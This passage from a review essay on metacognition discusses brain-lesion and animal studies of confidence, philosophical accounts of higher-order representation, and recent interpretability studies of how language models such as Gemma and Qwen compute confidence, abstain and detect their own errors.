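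Shrinking the signal lowers confidence but leaves metacognitive sensitivity intact, because the samples stay in the same order. It therefore can't explain cases in which people's ratings get worse at distinguishing their correct answers from their errors. In 2014, Fleming and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the very front of the brain, judged visual stimuli as accurately as other people, but their confidence tracked their accuracy less well. Their confidence about memories was unaffected, which makes it unlikely that they had misunderstood the scale or lost interest. It also suggests that any separate system is not a single all-purpose one.

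Experiments on animals allow more control than studies of brain damage. Lak and colleagues, also in 2014, temporarily inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that had learned to wait for a delayed reward after sorting odours. The rats sorted as accurately as before, but the time they were willing to wait no longer reflected how likely they were to be right. Komura and colleagues had earlier tested monkeys that could opt out of a visual judgement, and silenced part of the pulvinar, a deep brain structure with many connections to the visual cortex. The monkeys opted out more often but were no less accurate when they answered. A stricter standard for answering might explain the monkeys' behaviour, but it would not explain the rats' as easily.

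Rounis and colleagues reported in 2010 that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex reduced metacognitive sensitivity in healthy people, but Bor and colleagues did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment in 2017.

Together, the lesion and inactivation results are good evidence that some brain tissue contributes to confidence without being necessary for the choice. That is enough for two systems in the weakest sense, but it doesn't show what the tissue does. A direct readout also has to hold the evidence until the rating, compare it with a standard and turn the result into a number or a waiting time. Damage to any of these steps would add metacognitive noise without affecting choices, as in the noisy-copy model. To support second-order inference, an experiment would have to show that the damage stops people from using their answer as evidence, or from applying their beliefs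 about their own reliability.

The reverse pattern, blind insight, is more informative. In blind insight, choices are at chance but confidence is still higher for correct answers than for errors, so the confidence ratings must contain information that the choices lack. That information could come from a separate system, but it could also come from a signal that arrives too late to affect the choice.

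### Why a good fit does not settle the architecture

A fit describes the relationship between stimuli, choices and ratings, and different architectures can produce the same relationship. For example, a model with lognormal cut-offs predicts exactly the same data as one with an uncertain estimate of one's own noise, and the same is true of models with a noisy signal and models with noisy standards. More trials with the same task would not distinguish the models in either pair.

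Comparisons also test whole models rather than single mechanisms, as Shekhar and Rahnev point out about their own data. They add that several of their models might improve with a different kind of noise. The second-order model might have ranked higher with fixed cut-offs on the evidence or an observer who didn't know the difficulty, and the readout would have ranked lower without lognormal noise. A model's rank therefore depends partly on assumptions that are separate from whether people have one system or two.

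Models are more useful for this purpose when researchers combine them with an intervention. For example, in a study based on the cue task of Zheng and colleagues, patients with prefrontal damage could rate their confidence in some blocks and, in others, decide whether the evidence was strong enough to override a cue. If the damage made both kinds of judgement noisier, it would probably have affected a general ability to grade evidence. If it affected only the ratings, even though the cut-offs were equally far from the criterion, that would be much better evidence for a system specific to confidence.

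## When a confidence estimate counts as higher-order

Researchers could know exactly which signals feed a confidence rating and still disagree about what the rating represents. Suppose an observer judges whether dots moved left or right, and has a confidence of 0.73 in the answer "right". That is usually also the probability that the dots moved right, so researchers can't tell from the number alone whether the observer represents their own decision or only the motion of the dots.

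Much of the argument has been about animals, since a monkey that declines a hard question can't explain why.

### Acting on uncertainty without representing it

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, take the strictest view, that a state is higher-order only if it represents another mental state. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while the thought that one is uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order. Controlling another process is not enough, because attention constantly adjusts perception without representing it. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, similarly criticizes research on primates for often conflating executive control with metarepresentation (the representation of a representation).

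On this view, the animal must represent its own uncertainty, but it doesn't need a concept of uncertainty. Someone who sees a shadowy shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without recognising it as one. Similarly, an animal might represent its uncertainty crudely, without recognising it as uncertainty.

In the usual experiment, a macaque makes a judgement such as which of two lines is longer. A wrong answer brings a dull time-out, while choosing an opt-out symbol moves the animal straight to the next trial. Macaques choose the symbol more often as the judgement gets harder. Carruthers and Williams explain this as a response to risk. The monkey anticipates that neither answer is likely to earn a reward, dislikes the prospect, and prefers the option without a time-out. Its uncertainty guides its behaviour, but it only needs to represent a low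 chance of reward.

Capuchin monkeys failed to make good use of the opt-out symbol, so some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might simply be less sensitive to risk. Other researchers then raised the number of options from two to six, which cut a guesser's chance of reward from 50% to below 20%, and the capuchins began to opt out when it was sensible. The risk account predicted this, but the same result would be expected if capuchins represent their own uncertainty and had little reason to act on it when half of all guesses were rewarded.

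Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others gave autistic and non-autistic adults a version of the monkey task and a similar task in which they stated their confidence. Scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the monkey task but worse on the confidence task, and only scores on the confidence task were related to skill at working out what other people think. The low correlation between the tasks may partly reflect unreliable measurement, which is common with scores of this sort. If both scores had the test-retest reliability of 0.42 that Rahnev found for the meta-d′ ratio, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only about 0.2. Unreliability explains the difference between the groups less easily. Even so, as Carruthers and Williams concede, opting out in the monkey task could depend on a separate, implicit kind of metacognition.

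*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* argues against the risk account on the grounds that people's feelings of certainty vary in ways that their probability estimates do not. If that is right, those feelings are more than estimates of what will happen in the world. But this wouldn't show that monkeys have such feelings, or that monkeys opt out because of them.

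### Metacognition without metarepresentation

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, objects that requiring metarepresentation settles by definition a question that experiments should answer. Proust instead proposes procedural metacognition, in which an agent monitors and controls its own thinking without representing it as thinking. The agent relies on cues from the activity itself, such as how soon an answer comes to mind, how long the process takes and how many rival answers appear. These cues produce feelings of ease or doubt, which guide the decision to go on or give up. The agent learns from success and failure which cues to trust.

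Children provide some of the best evidence that this ability is separate from self-description. In a memory experiment by Paulus, Proust and Sodian, children aged three and a half rated their confidence on a row of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pictures they had remembered than for pictures they hadn't. But they looked longer at the confident smileys when they had remembered correctly, so they registered the difference before they could report it.

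A second experiment is less persuasive. Goupil and Kouider had infants of 12 and 18 months watch an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes, then wait, point to a box and search it. The toy was in a pocket they couldn't reach, so how long they searched could serve as a measure of confidence. Search time depended on both the length of the wait and whether they had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that a fading memory would have made it depend on the wait alone. But memories can differ in strength after equal waits, just as samples differ between identical showings of the dots. A strong memory would lead an infant both to point correctly and to search longer, so search time would be a direct readout of memory.

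Shea, Boldt and colleagues proposed a condition between these positions in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014). Suppose a group of neurons represents the length of a line by its average firing rate. How much the firing rate varies from neuron to neuron carries information about how reliable that representation is. This correlation is only metacognitive information, which the brain may never use. It becomes a metacognitive representation when the brain uses it for control, for example by giving the perceived length less weight.

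They call this automatic kind system 1 metacognition and think many animals have it. System 2 metacognition, which they think is probably unique to humans, makes such information conscious and reportable. They suggest its main purpose is to coordinate people who are working together, so that a pair of observers can give more weight to whoever had the better view.

The condition for system 1 seems too easy to meet. Anyone who judges a line by both sight and touch should rely less on whichever is noisier, because that gives the best estimate. Fleming treats this sensitivity to uncertainty as an ordinary part of perception and says that it is not by itself evidence of metacognition. In Fleming's account, confidence qualifies when it concerns one's own proposition or decision, because the conditions that would make it accurate (its correctness conditions) then include a mental state of one's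 own.

Kepecs and Mainen, who proposed the readout model for rats, allowed in 2012 that a confidence assessment may be considered higher-order, but maintained that elementary neural computations, available to many species, can produce it. This is a useful warning against assuming that a judgement about a decision needs elaborate machinery. But it leaves open what makes the output of a simple circuit a judgement about the decision.

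Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, addresses a different judgement, the report that one is aware of something. This report is an inference about the system that produces perceptual content, and the inferred variable ranges from "absent" to "present". Being aware of an apple differs greatly from being aware of a hammer, but being unaware of an apple is much like being unaware of a hammer, as the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* explains. "Present" therefore covers many perceptual states and "absent" very few.

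Suppose half the dot trials contain no motion, so that the sample centres on 0, and the other half are split evenly between left and right. A sample of 2 then makes it 70% likely that there was motion and, if there was, 98% likely that it was rightward. An observer can therefore be much more confident about the direction of any motion than about whether there was motion at all.

Whether the extra variable is higher-order in the strict sense is debatable. "Fruit" is a more abstract category than "apple", but it doesn't describe anyone's mind. Similarly, "some motion was present" could be just a more general claim about the screen. To satisfy Carruthers and Williams, the variable would have to represent the observer's own perceptual state.

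### Five kinds of confidence signal

None of these researchers has ruled on the following list, so the table applies their definitions to it. The question is whether each signal would count as metacognition about the original choice:

| Signal | Carruthers and Williams | Proust | Shea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain readout | No | Yes, if it regulates the task | Yes, if it guides control |
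| Noisy readout | No | Yes, if it regulates the task | Yes, if it guides control |
| Later look at the stimulus | No | Yes, if it regulates the task | Yes, if it guides control |
| Second classifier that never receives the answer | No | No | No |
| Full second-order inference | Only if it represents the process behind the choice | Yes, if it regulates the task | Yes, if it guides control |

Under Kepecs and Mainen's looser usage, direct readouts of the decision variable would count as higher-order, and a later look at the evidence probably would too. Under Fleming's model of awareness, only second-order inference would count, and only in part. Second-order inference relies on a model of how one's own signals arise, but it estimates whether an answer was correct, not whether one was aware of anything.

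Adding noise to a readout does not make the confidence estimate higher-order, because a noisy copy of evidence about the dots is still evidence about the dots, even if it is in a different brain area.

The later look is the hardest case to judge. After samples of 0.5 and −1.2, the observer's confidence in "right" is 0.20, which closely resembles the thought "I got that wrong". But a strict reader can break that thought into two first-order parts, that the dots moved left and that the finger pressed "right". The observer can notice a key press, which is a bodily movement, without representing any mental state.

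Fleming suggests that such late evidence could keep building up for left or right, or could instead build up for "correct" or "incorrect". In a two-choice task these differ only in sign, but researchers can distinguish them in a recording, because a signal of the second kind should rise after any error, whichever way the dots moved. Fleming reads the brain signal that Murphy and colleagues recorded after errors as this second kind. If this reading is right, the brain not only improves its estimate of the dots but also recodes the evidence by its bearing on the choice, and the resulting error signal is accurate only if the choice was wrong. This is a modest kind of higher-order content, since it doesn't include why the choice went wrong or how often such choices do.

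Full second-order inference can go further, because it includes an estimate of how reliable the deciding process is. But a network could match the formula's output without representing the noise in its decisions. For example, it might learn from many trials that a confidence variable of 0 and the answer "right" should produce 0.69, and store that as one entry in a long table. There is a good argument that a system represents its own reliability only if it has an estimate of that reliability that it can revise and apply to new cases.

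### A separate signal can still be about the world

The second classifier shows why finding a physically separate confidence signal would not settle whether a confidence estimate is higher-order. Suppose the classifier receives the same dots as the observer as input, has its own independent noise, and reports high confidence when its sample is more than 1 from the criterion. If the motion strength is 0.5 on a random half of the trials and 2 on the other half, the observer will be correct on 89% of the trials where the classifier reports high confidence and on 75% of the rest, even though the classifier never receives the observer's answer.

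The classifier thus gives a useful forecast of someone's accuracy by detecting which clips are easy, although it has no information about whether anyone has answered. With only one motion strength and independent noise, the forecast would be worthless, because the observer would be correct on 84% of trials whatever the classifier's output.

Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that correlations cannot distinguish a metarepresentation from a signal about the world. When a red object moves past, a brain state that represents it depends on an earlier state that represents movement. The later state may well correlate better with the earlier state than with the object, since perception sometimes goes wrong before the earlier state. If a signal were about whatever it correlated with most strongly, much of vision would represent other visual states instead of the world.

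The rule gives strange results for the dots too. In the worked example, a separate confidence variable has a correlation of 0.71 with the direction of motion. If its noise is independent, its correlation with the decision variable is only 0.50, so under the rule it is a signal about the dots. If the two variables' noise has a correlation of 0.6, their overall correlation rises to 0.80, and the same confidence variable becomes a signal about the observer's decision. The switch comes when the noise correlation passes 0.41, but sharing more noise doesn't seem enough to change what a signal is about.

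Sebastián and Artiga consider whether a signal's function could help determine what it is about. On this proposal, a signal is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to indicate. Nicholas Shea has used an argument of this kind for brain signals that register the difference between expected and actual reward. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, he holds that these signals indicate that an internal estimate of reward was inaccurate. They would then be about the estimate as well as the reward.

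Function is easier to establish in a machine, because engineers know what they trained it to do. One classifier might learn to predict the direction of the dots, and another might learn from the same clips to predict whether a separate system will answer correctly. By the functional standard, only the second classifier's output is about that system's success. But if neither classifier receives that system's answer, both may rely on how clear the motion is. A training target therefore shows what a signal is for, but the signal may serve that purpose without representing the decision.

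### If the same inference works for other people

One objection to second-order inference is that nothing in its calculation seems specific to oneself. The objection arises from Fleming and Daw's own introduction of the model, which starts with one person rating another's choice and then applies the same formula to a person rating their own.

The problem goes further, because the same formula applies when the actor is replaced by a smoke alarm, which has no mind. If the alarm is ringing, you smell nothing, and you have some idea how often it goes off by mistake, the formula gives the probability of a fire.

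One reply accepts that the same calculation can assess our own decisions and other people's. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, holds that a single "mindreading" faculty supplies all our knowledge of thoughts, whether our own or someone else's. If so, we should expect one calculation to work for both. Judging that another person's decision was wrong is still a thought about a decision, so it is higher-order even though it isn't about oneself. The objection then shows only that "higher-order" and "about oneself" are different properties.

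Using a smoke alarm as evidence requires treating its ringing as a sign of fire that can be false. This already involves representing a representation, though not a mental one. When the source is a decision, whether someone else's or one's own, taking the same attitude means representing a mental state. Whether a confidence estimate is a judgement about a mind therefore depends on the source being judged, which the formula for computing the estimate doesn't specify on its own.

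A second reply is that an observer who judges both their own choices and a partner's must apply the right estimate of reliability to each. Fleming reviews experiments by Wittmann and colleagues in which people tracked their own performance and other people's, and sometimes merged the two. They did so more when magnetic stimulation disrupted their dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. If people can confuse these records, they presumably have one for themselves, and the inference becomes self-directed when it uses that record.

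Proust takes a third view in *How does metacognition work?*, that the crucial information for judging a performance comes from the activity that the performance sets going. For example, only the person trying to recall a name can feel how slowly it is coming. Proust also rejects the comparison with Carruthers's theory that we use the same capacities for ourselves and for others. Shea and colleagues likewise note that a person's automatic learning has direct access to signals in their own head but not to those in anyone else's.

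A system does have private access to its own states, but that doesn't show that second-order inference is what makes a confidence estimate higher-order. A plain readout has the most direct access possible, since it uses the decision variable itself, yet it has the weakest claim to represent a decision. Access makes a judgement depend on the system's own states without making it about them. The second reply is better, because second-order inference is a good sign of higher-order content when the system represents the source's reliability. It is self-directed when the system assigns that reliability to its own decisions.

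### Four tests for a machine

The models imply four tests for any machine that gives answers and confidence estimates. They are a derivation from the models and not an established procedure. Imagine a machine that classifies clips of moving dots, with an experimenter who can read its decision variable and alter its internal states. The tests ask whether its confidence carries information about correctness beyond the decision variable, whether its own choice shifts its confidence when other evidence stays the same, whether its confidence follows a change in its own reliability when the input stays the same, and whether it treats its own answer differently from an identical answer by an agent of different reliability. The models lead us to expect these results:

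| Signal | Extra information | Effect of own choice | Follows own reliability | Weighs own answer against another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain readout | No | No | No | No |
| Noisy readout | No | No | Only if it estimates its own noise | No |
| Later look | Yes | No | No | No |
| Second classifier | Yes, if difficulty varies | No | No | No |
| Full second-order inference | Usually | Usually | If its beliefs keep up | If it has beliefs about both |

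To test whether confidence uses extra information, the experimenter collects trials on which the decision variable had the same value and checks whether confidence still separates correct answers from errors. In the worked example, when the decision variable is 0.5, the answer "right" is correct 73% of the time. Suppose the machine then takes a second sample. Its answer was correct on 94% of the trials where that sample is above 0, and on 34% of those where it is below.

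A confidence estimate that adds information beyond the decision variable can't be either kind of readout, because it draws on something the variable lacks. It isn't necessarily higher-order, though, since a later look or a second classifier would also add information without representing the decision. The experimenter must also record the whole decision variable, which in a choice among several options includes every option's score. If only the winner's score were recorded, a confidence estimate that used the runner-up's score would seem to add information even though that score is part of the decision variable.

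A machine that fails this test may still be using second-order inference. If it has only a noisy copy of its decision variable, it can't add information about the dots, but it may still use its answer to compensate for the noise.

To test how the machine's own choice affects its estimate, the experimenter copies its internal state after it has answered and changes only the record of what it chose. The machine then estimates the probability that the dots moved right, so that its estimate doesn't change just because it is rating a different answer. With a confidence variable of 0, full second-order inference gives 0.69 if the record is "right" and 0.31 if it is "left". With a confidence variable of −0.7, it gives 0.44 for "right" and 0.13 for "left". A machine that reads the direction from the confidence variable alone gives the same estimate for both records.

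A machine that passes is using its choice, but perhaps not as evidence. It might have a bias towards consistency that adds a fixed amount of confidence to whichever answer it gave. Or the act of responding might raise its confidence, as holding down keys did for the people tested by Filevich and colleagues. To rule out a fixed bonus, the experimenter can make the confidence variable noisier and let the machine learn that it has changed. If the machine treats its choice as evidence, the choice should then affect the estimate more. Failure is again ambiguous, because a machine whose evidence is perfectly preserved should show no effect of its choice at all.

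**Following its own reliability.** The experimenter now adds noise inside the machine and shows it the same clips. If the standard deviation of the decision variable rises from 1 to 2, accuracy falls from 84% to 69%. The average confidence of a plain readout that keeps its old formula rises from 0.84 to 0.88, because the extra noise puts more samples far from the criterion. A machine with an accurate estimate of its new reliability would have an average confidence of 0.69.

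Adding noise is a better test than weakening the signal. Halving the signal while leaving the noise alone also reduces accuracy to 69%, but it brings samples closer to the criterion, so confidence from the unchanged readout drops to 0.80. That drop could be mistaken for detection of a fault, although it reflects only weaker evidence.

Passing shows that confidence depends on something that tracks the machine's own reliability, but this could be quite simple. If the machine gets feedback, it might keep a running average of its recent success. A readout like CASANDRE, which divides the evidence by an estimate of its own noise, would pass if that estimate were updated to reflect the damage. The machine might also lower its confidence whenever the evidence fluctuates, whether the cause is a fault in its circuits or a flicker on the screen. The experimenter could check for this by switching to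 new, perfectly steady clips. A machine that had attributed the fluctuations to itself should be less confident from the first new clip, while one that had attributed them to the old clips should not.

**Its own answer and another agent's.** For the last test, the machine again estimates the probability of rightward motion, and the experimenter holds its confidence variable at 0. It learns that someone answered "right". What varies is who answered, how accurate they are and how much noise they share with the machine's confidence variable:

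| Who answered "right" | Accuracy | Shared noise (ρ) | Probability of rightward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine itself | 84% | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| An independent agent | 84% | 0 | 0.84 |
| A less accurate independent agent | 69% | 0 | 0.69 |
| A duplicate with the same shared noise | 84% | 0.6 | 0.69 |

The machine should trust an equally accurate stranger more than itself, because the stranger's errors are independent of the noise in the machine's own confidence variable. It should give a much less accurate stranger exactly the weight it gives itself. Favouritism towards anything labelled "mine" would not produce these results, so changing the agents' accuracy would show whether the machine's trust depends on the evidence or the label.

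A machine that passed would be using the reliability of particular sources, including itself. Of the four results, this comes closest to the content that second-order inference needs. It does not show that the machine has a special kind of self-knowledge, because a correct calculation treats the machine and its duplicate alike.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the machine has learned a weight for each source from feedback and adds these weights to its evidence. After enough training, the weights could reproduce every row of the table. To make this less likely, the experimenter could introduce an unfamiliar agent, give the machine a few of the agent's past answers along with the correct ones, and then change how much noise the machine and agent share. A machine that represents reliability and shared noise separately should adjust on the first trial, while one with a single learned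 weight would need further feedback.

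## Confidence signals measured in language models

Language models suit such tests well because they can answer questions and rate their confidence in words while experimenters read and change their internal states. Most of the detailed experiments come from a group at Google DeepMind that has applied models of human and animal confidence to machines. Some of the group's results look like a direct readout of the decision variable, and others like second-order inference.

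### Logits, activations and stated confidence

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue the text, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two answers, A and B, are possible, the conversion is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(logit of A − logit of B)))

This has the same form as the readout formula for the moving dots. A logit difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, just as a sample of 0.5 did in the worked example. If a model always picks the more probable token, it answers A when the logit difference is above 0 and B when the difference is below 0, so the logit difference is the model's decision variable.

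The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and the answer log-probability is the natural logarithm of that product. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer probability of 0.4 and a log-probability of −0.92. Researchers often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long answers don't automatically score worse. Verbal confidence is the number or phrase, such as "highly likely", that a model outputs when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

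A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model used in many of these experiments, has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token at each layer. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to predict a property such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Interventions can show whether the model uses it. In activation patching, the experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In steering, the experimenter adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as the average difference in activations between high-confidence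 and low-confidence trials.

Most of these studies score a signal by the area under its ROC curve. This area can measure how well the signal separates correct answers from errors, or how well it predicts something else, such as whether the model will decline to answer.

### The logit difference as a readout

The case for a readout comes mainly from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. In three simple visual tasks, models that can read images had to judge which of two noisy patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was angular or round. A deterministic model gives the same logits every time it receives the same image, so it has no trial-to-trial noise like that in humans. The researchers therefore made many images for each level of difficulty, varying only irrelevant details such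 as the exact pattern of noise.

Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference were more likely to be correct. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the contrast task, difficulty alone predicted correctness with an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the size of the logit difference alone and 0.93 for the two together. The logit difference also showed the folded X. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, which reasons in text before answering, gave the same results, except that Gemma 3 12B's errors on the contrast task produced a flat line instead of a falling one.

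The pattern also held when Qwen had to answer from memory. Qwen judged which of two cities had more people for 50,000 pairs and was correct on only 62%. At any given ratio of populations, its answer was still more likely to be correct when the logit difference was larger, and the folded X appeared again.

These results show that the logit difference is a good decision variable, but not that a model uses it to judge its own answer. The folded X cannot settle that question, because simulations of all three families of models produce it. An abstention task provides more direct evidence. After Qwen answered a contrast question, the researchers showed it the image and its answer again and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of those it kept, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its answers. The logit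 difference was a better predictor of which answers Qwen kept than the difficulty of the image was.

Kumaran and colleagues describe this policy as close to a simple threshold on the logit difference, because the two matched on 91.6% of trials. But two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would match on about 78% by chance. Qwen's threshold was also far too high, since 91% of the answers it withheld were correct. It ranked its answers well but didn't apply the probability given in its instructions. Comparing the evidence with its own cut-off, without computing a probability, could produce this pattern, but so could a general bias toward withholding answers.

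The folded X did not appear in more complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, such as whether there were equal numbers of two kinds of object. The researchers blurred the images to different degrees. At a given level of blur, correct answers still tended to have a larger logit difference than errors. But as the images became clearer, the difference on errors stayed roughly flat or rose slightly.

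The researchers don't count this as evidence against a readout, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what pattern a good readout should produce. That seems right. Rausch and Zehetleitner's driver in the rain had good reason to be more confident in clear conditions, even when wrong, and a model that registers how clear an image is might be too.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

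In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) examined abstention in four language models using 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The models first chose among four answers, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. The probability it assigned to its first-round answer predicted whether it would abstain in the second round, with an effect about ten times that of the question's general difficulty.

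The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. The model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that connects confidence with abstention.

The steering clearly caused the change in behaviour, but the 67% partly follows by definition. Abstaining was one of the five options, and the researchers measured the shift in confidence as probability moving from that option to the other four. A model that picks the most probable option necessarily abstains less when probability shifts this way. The steering pattern also came from trials that differed in how strongly the model preferred its best answer to abstaining, so it may have encoded a willingness to answer as well as confidence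 in the answer. The prediction from first-round confidence is cleaner evidence, because the researchers measured that confidence before abstaining was an option.

The results so far fit a readout. But the models also gave verbal ratings after seeing their own answers, and these ratings predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. This held in all four models, although the verbal ratings were worse at separating correct answers from errors. Kumaran and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a second-order account but does not establish one.

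### A signal cached after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model works out its verbal confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or forms an estimate as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves it later. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The model's processing at each token can't use later text, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the model read the request.

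They found such a signal. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with the signal moving from the line break to the last token. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of it. In another experiment, they transplanted the line-break activations from a question the model had answered with low confidence into one it had answered with high confidence. Its confidence dropped, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Transplants between two high-confidence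 questions did not have this effect, so the line break must carry information about confidence and not just the content of an answer.

The researchers also blocked the flow of information between particular tokens. With a short prompt, blocking information from the line break to the final token changed the rating on about 21% of trials. Blocking information from the question and answer to the final token changed it on about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored estimate instead of computing a new one when asked.

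This stored estimate reflects more than the answer's log-probability. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including their average and their minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token at the token just before the answer, but steering, patching or averaging out the activations there had no effect on confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for Fleming and Daw's second-order account, in which confidence is an evaluation separate from the process that produced the answer.

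Most of the findings also held for mathematics questions, for numerical ratings and for Qwen 2.5 7B. They held partly for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Restoring or transplanting the line-break activations affected Magistral's confidence, but averaging them out did not, probably because the reasoning text contained much of the same information.

### Detecting and correcting errors

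The same group then tested error detection in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. The model answered yes for 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected about a third of its errors.

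The model's verbal confidence predicted which of its errors it would catch, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74. Log-probabilities were no better than chance, at 0.48. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 0.70 and 0.53. A probe on the line-break activations did much better, at 0.96, although at that point the model had not yet read the request to check its answer. When the model called an answer wrong, it seems to have used the signal cached at the line break and hardly at all the probability of the answer.

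In the patching experiments, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced the model's sensitivity to its errors from a d′ of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Averaging out the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. The signal at the line break is therefore enough to support error detection, but not necessary for it.

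Finally, the researchers asked the model what it now believed was the correct answer, and its accuracy rose to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had identified as wrong and 27% of those it had not. Roughly a third of these changes produced the correct answer. Neither verbal confidence nor log-probabilities predicted which changes would succeed. The line-break probe predicted this weakly, with an area under the curve of 0.61 over 856 trials. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix a mistake, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small effect. The effect was larger when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

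### Is the cached signal second-order?

These experiments provide good evidence that verbal confidence has a source other than the answer log-probability, but much weaker evidence that this source is second-order inference.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a pure readout could never indicate that an answer is wrong, because a model that always picks the most probable token has maximal confidence in its own answer. This is true when there are two options, but a trivia question has thousands of possible answers, so a readout can show that even the best one is probably wrong. However, the researchers also found that log-probabilities did not predict which errors Gemma would catch, so Gemma's error detection didn't work this way.

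Changing to a better answer is stronger evidence of second-order inference, since a direct readout would favor the option already chosen. But greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "San" with a probability of 0.40 or "Boston" with 0.35, and "Diego" follows "San" half the time. Greedy decoding produces "San Diego", with a probability of 0.20, although "Boston" had 0.35. A model could improve on such an answer without evaluating its decision.

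The researchers correctly point out that greedy decoding rules out improvement by lucky resampling, but it doesn't rule out the kind described above. The second answers also had an advantage because they were usually longer and often included reasoning, whereas the model had to give its first answer without any. Part of the gain of 3.7 percentage points may come from the chance to reason.

The comparison between 10% and 38% is also limited because the six summaries describe only the tokens of the chosen answer and leave out the alternatives. A model could give its chosen answer the same probability whether the rest went mostly to one alternative or was spread over a hundred. If verbal confidence depended on the gap between the leading options, as people's ratings did in Li and Ma's experiment, the summaries would not capture this, even though the gap is part of the decision variable.

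It is unsurprising that the cached signal is separate from the log-probability, because a language model computes its probabilities at the top layer. A token at layer 25 can draw on earlier tokens only as they were represented in lower layers, so a signal that takes effect at layers 21 to 25 of 62 can't be a copy of the finished probability. The null results just before the answer indicate that the model doesn't take its confidence from an unfinished version of the probability at that position either.

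The most plausible alternative is that the cached signal comes from reassessing the question once the answer is available. The model has to retrieve an answer to produce one, but at the line break it has both the question and the answer as input and can assess how well they fit. Kumaran and colleagues compare this with the difference between recall and recognition, since a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The comparison is apt, but it supports the alternative, because recognising that Sydney is not the capital of Australia is a judgement about Australia and requires no beliefs about how the answer was produced or how reliable its source is.

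The researchers tested whether the signal reflects only how well the model knows the topic. They asked each question 20 times with some randomness and counted how often the model was correct. After they controlled for this measure, the line-break probe still helped to predict which answers the model would change and which second answers would be correct. This is good evidence against the idea that the signal only detects easy questions. It shows that the signal concerns a particular answer, but not that it concerns the process that chose the answer.

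Activations also contain some information about verbal confidence before the model has an answer to evaluate. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues could predict 39% of the variance in verbal confidence from activations just before the model answered. Those questions were multiple-choice, and the model had already seen the options. With open questions, activations at the corresponding position predicted about 20% of the variance, compared with 75% at the line break.

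Gemma also detected errors in answers it had not written. The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 questions and presented them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also worked on GPT-4o's. These results are compatible with second-order inference, which can concern someone else's decision. But such inference depends on how reliable the decider is, and Gemma had no information about the candidate. Judging how well each answer fit the question would explain all of these results.

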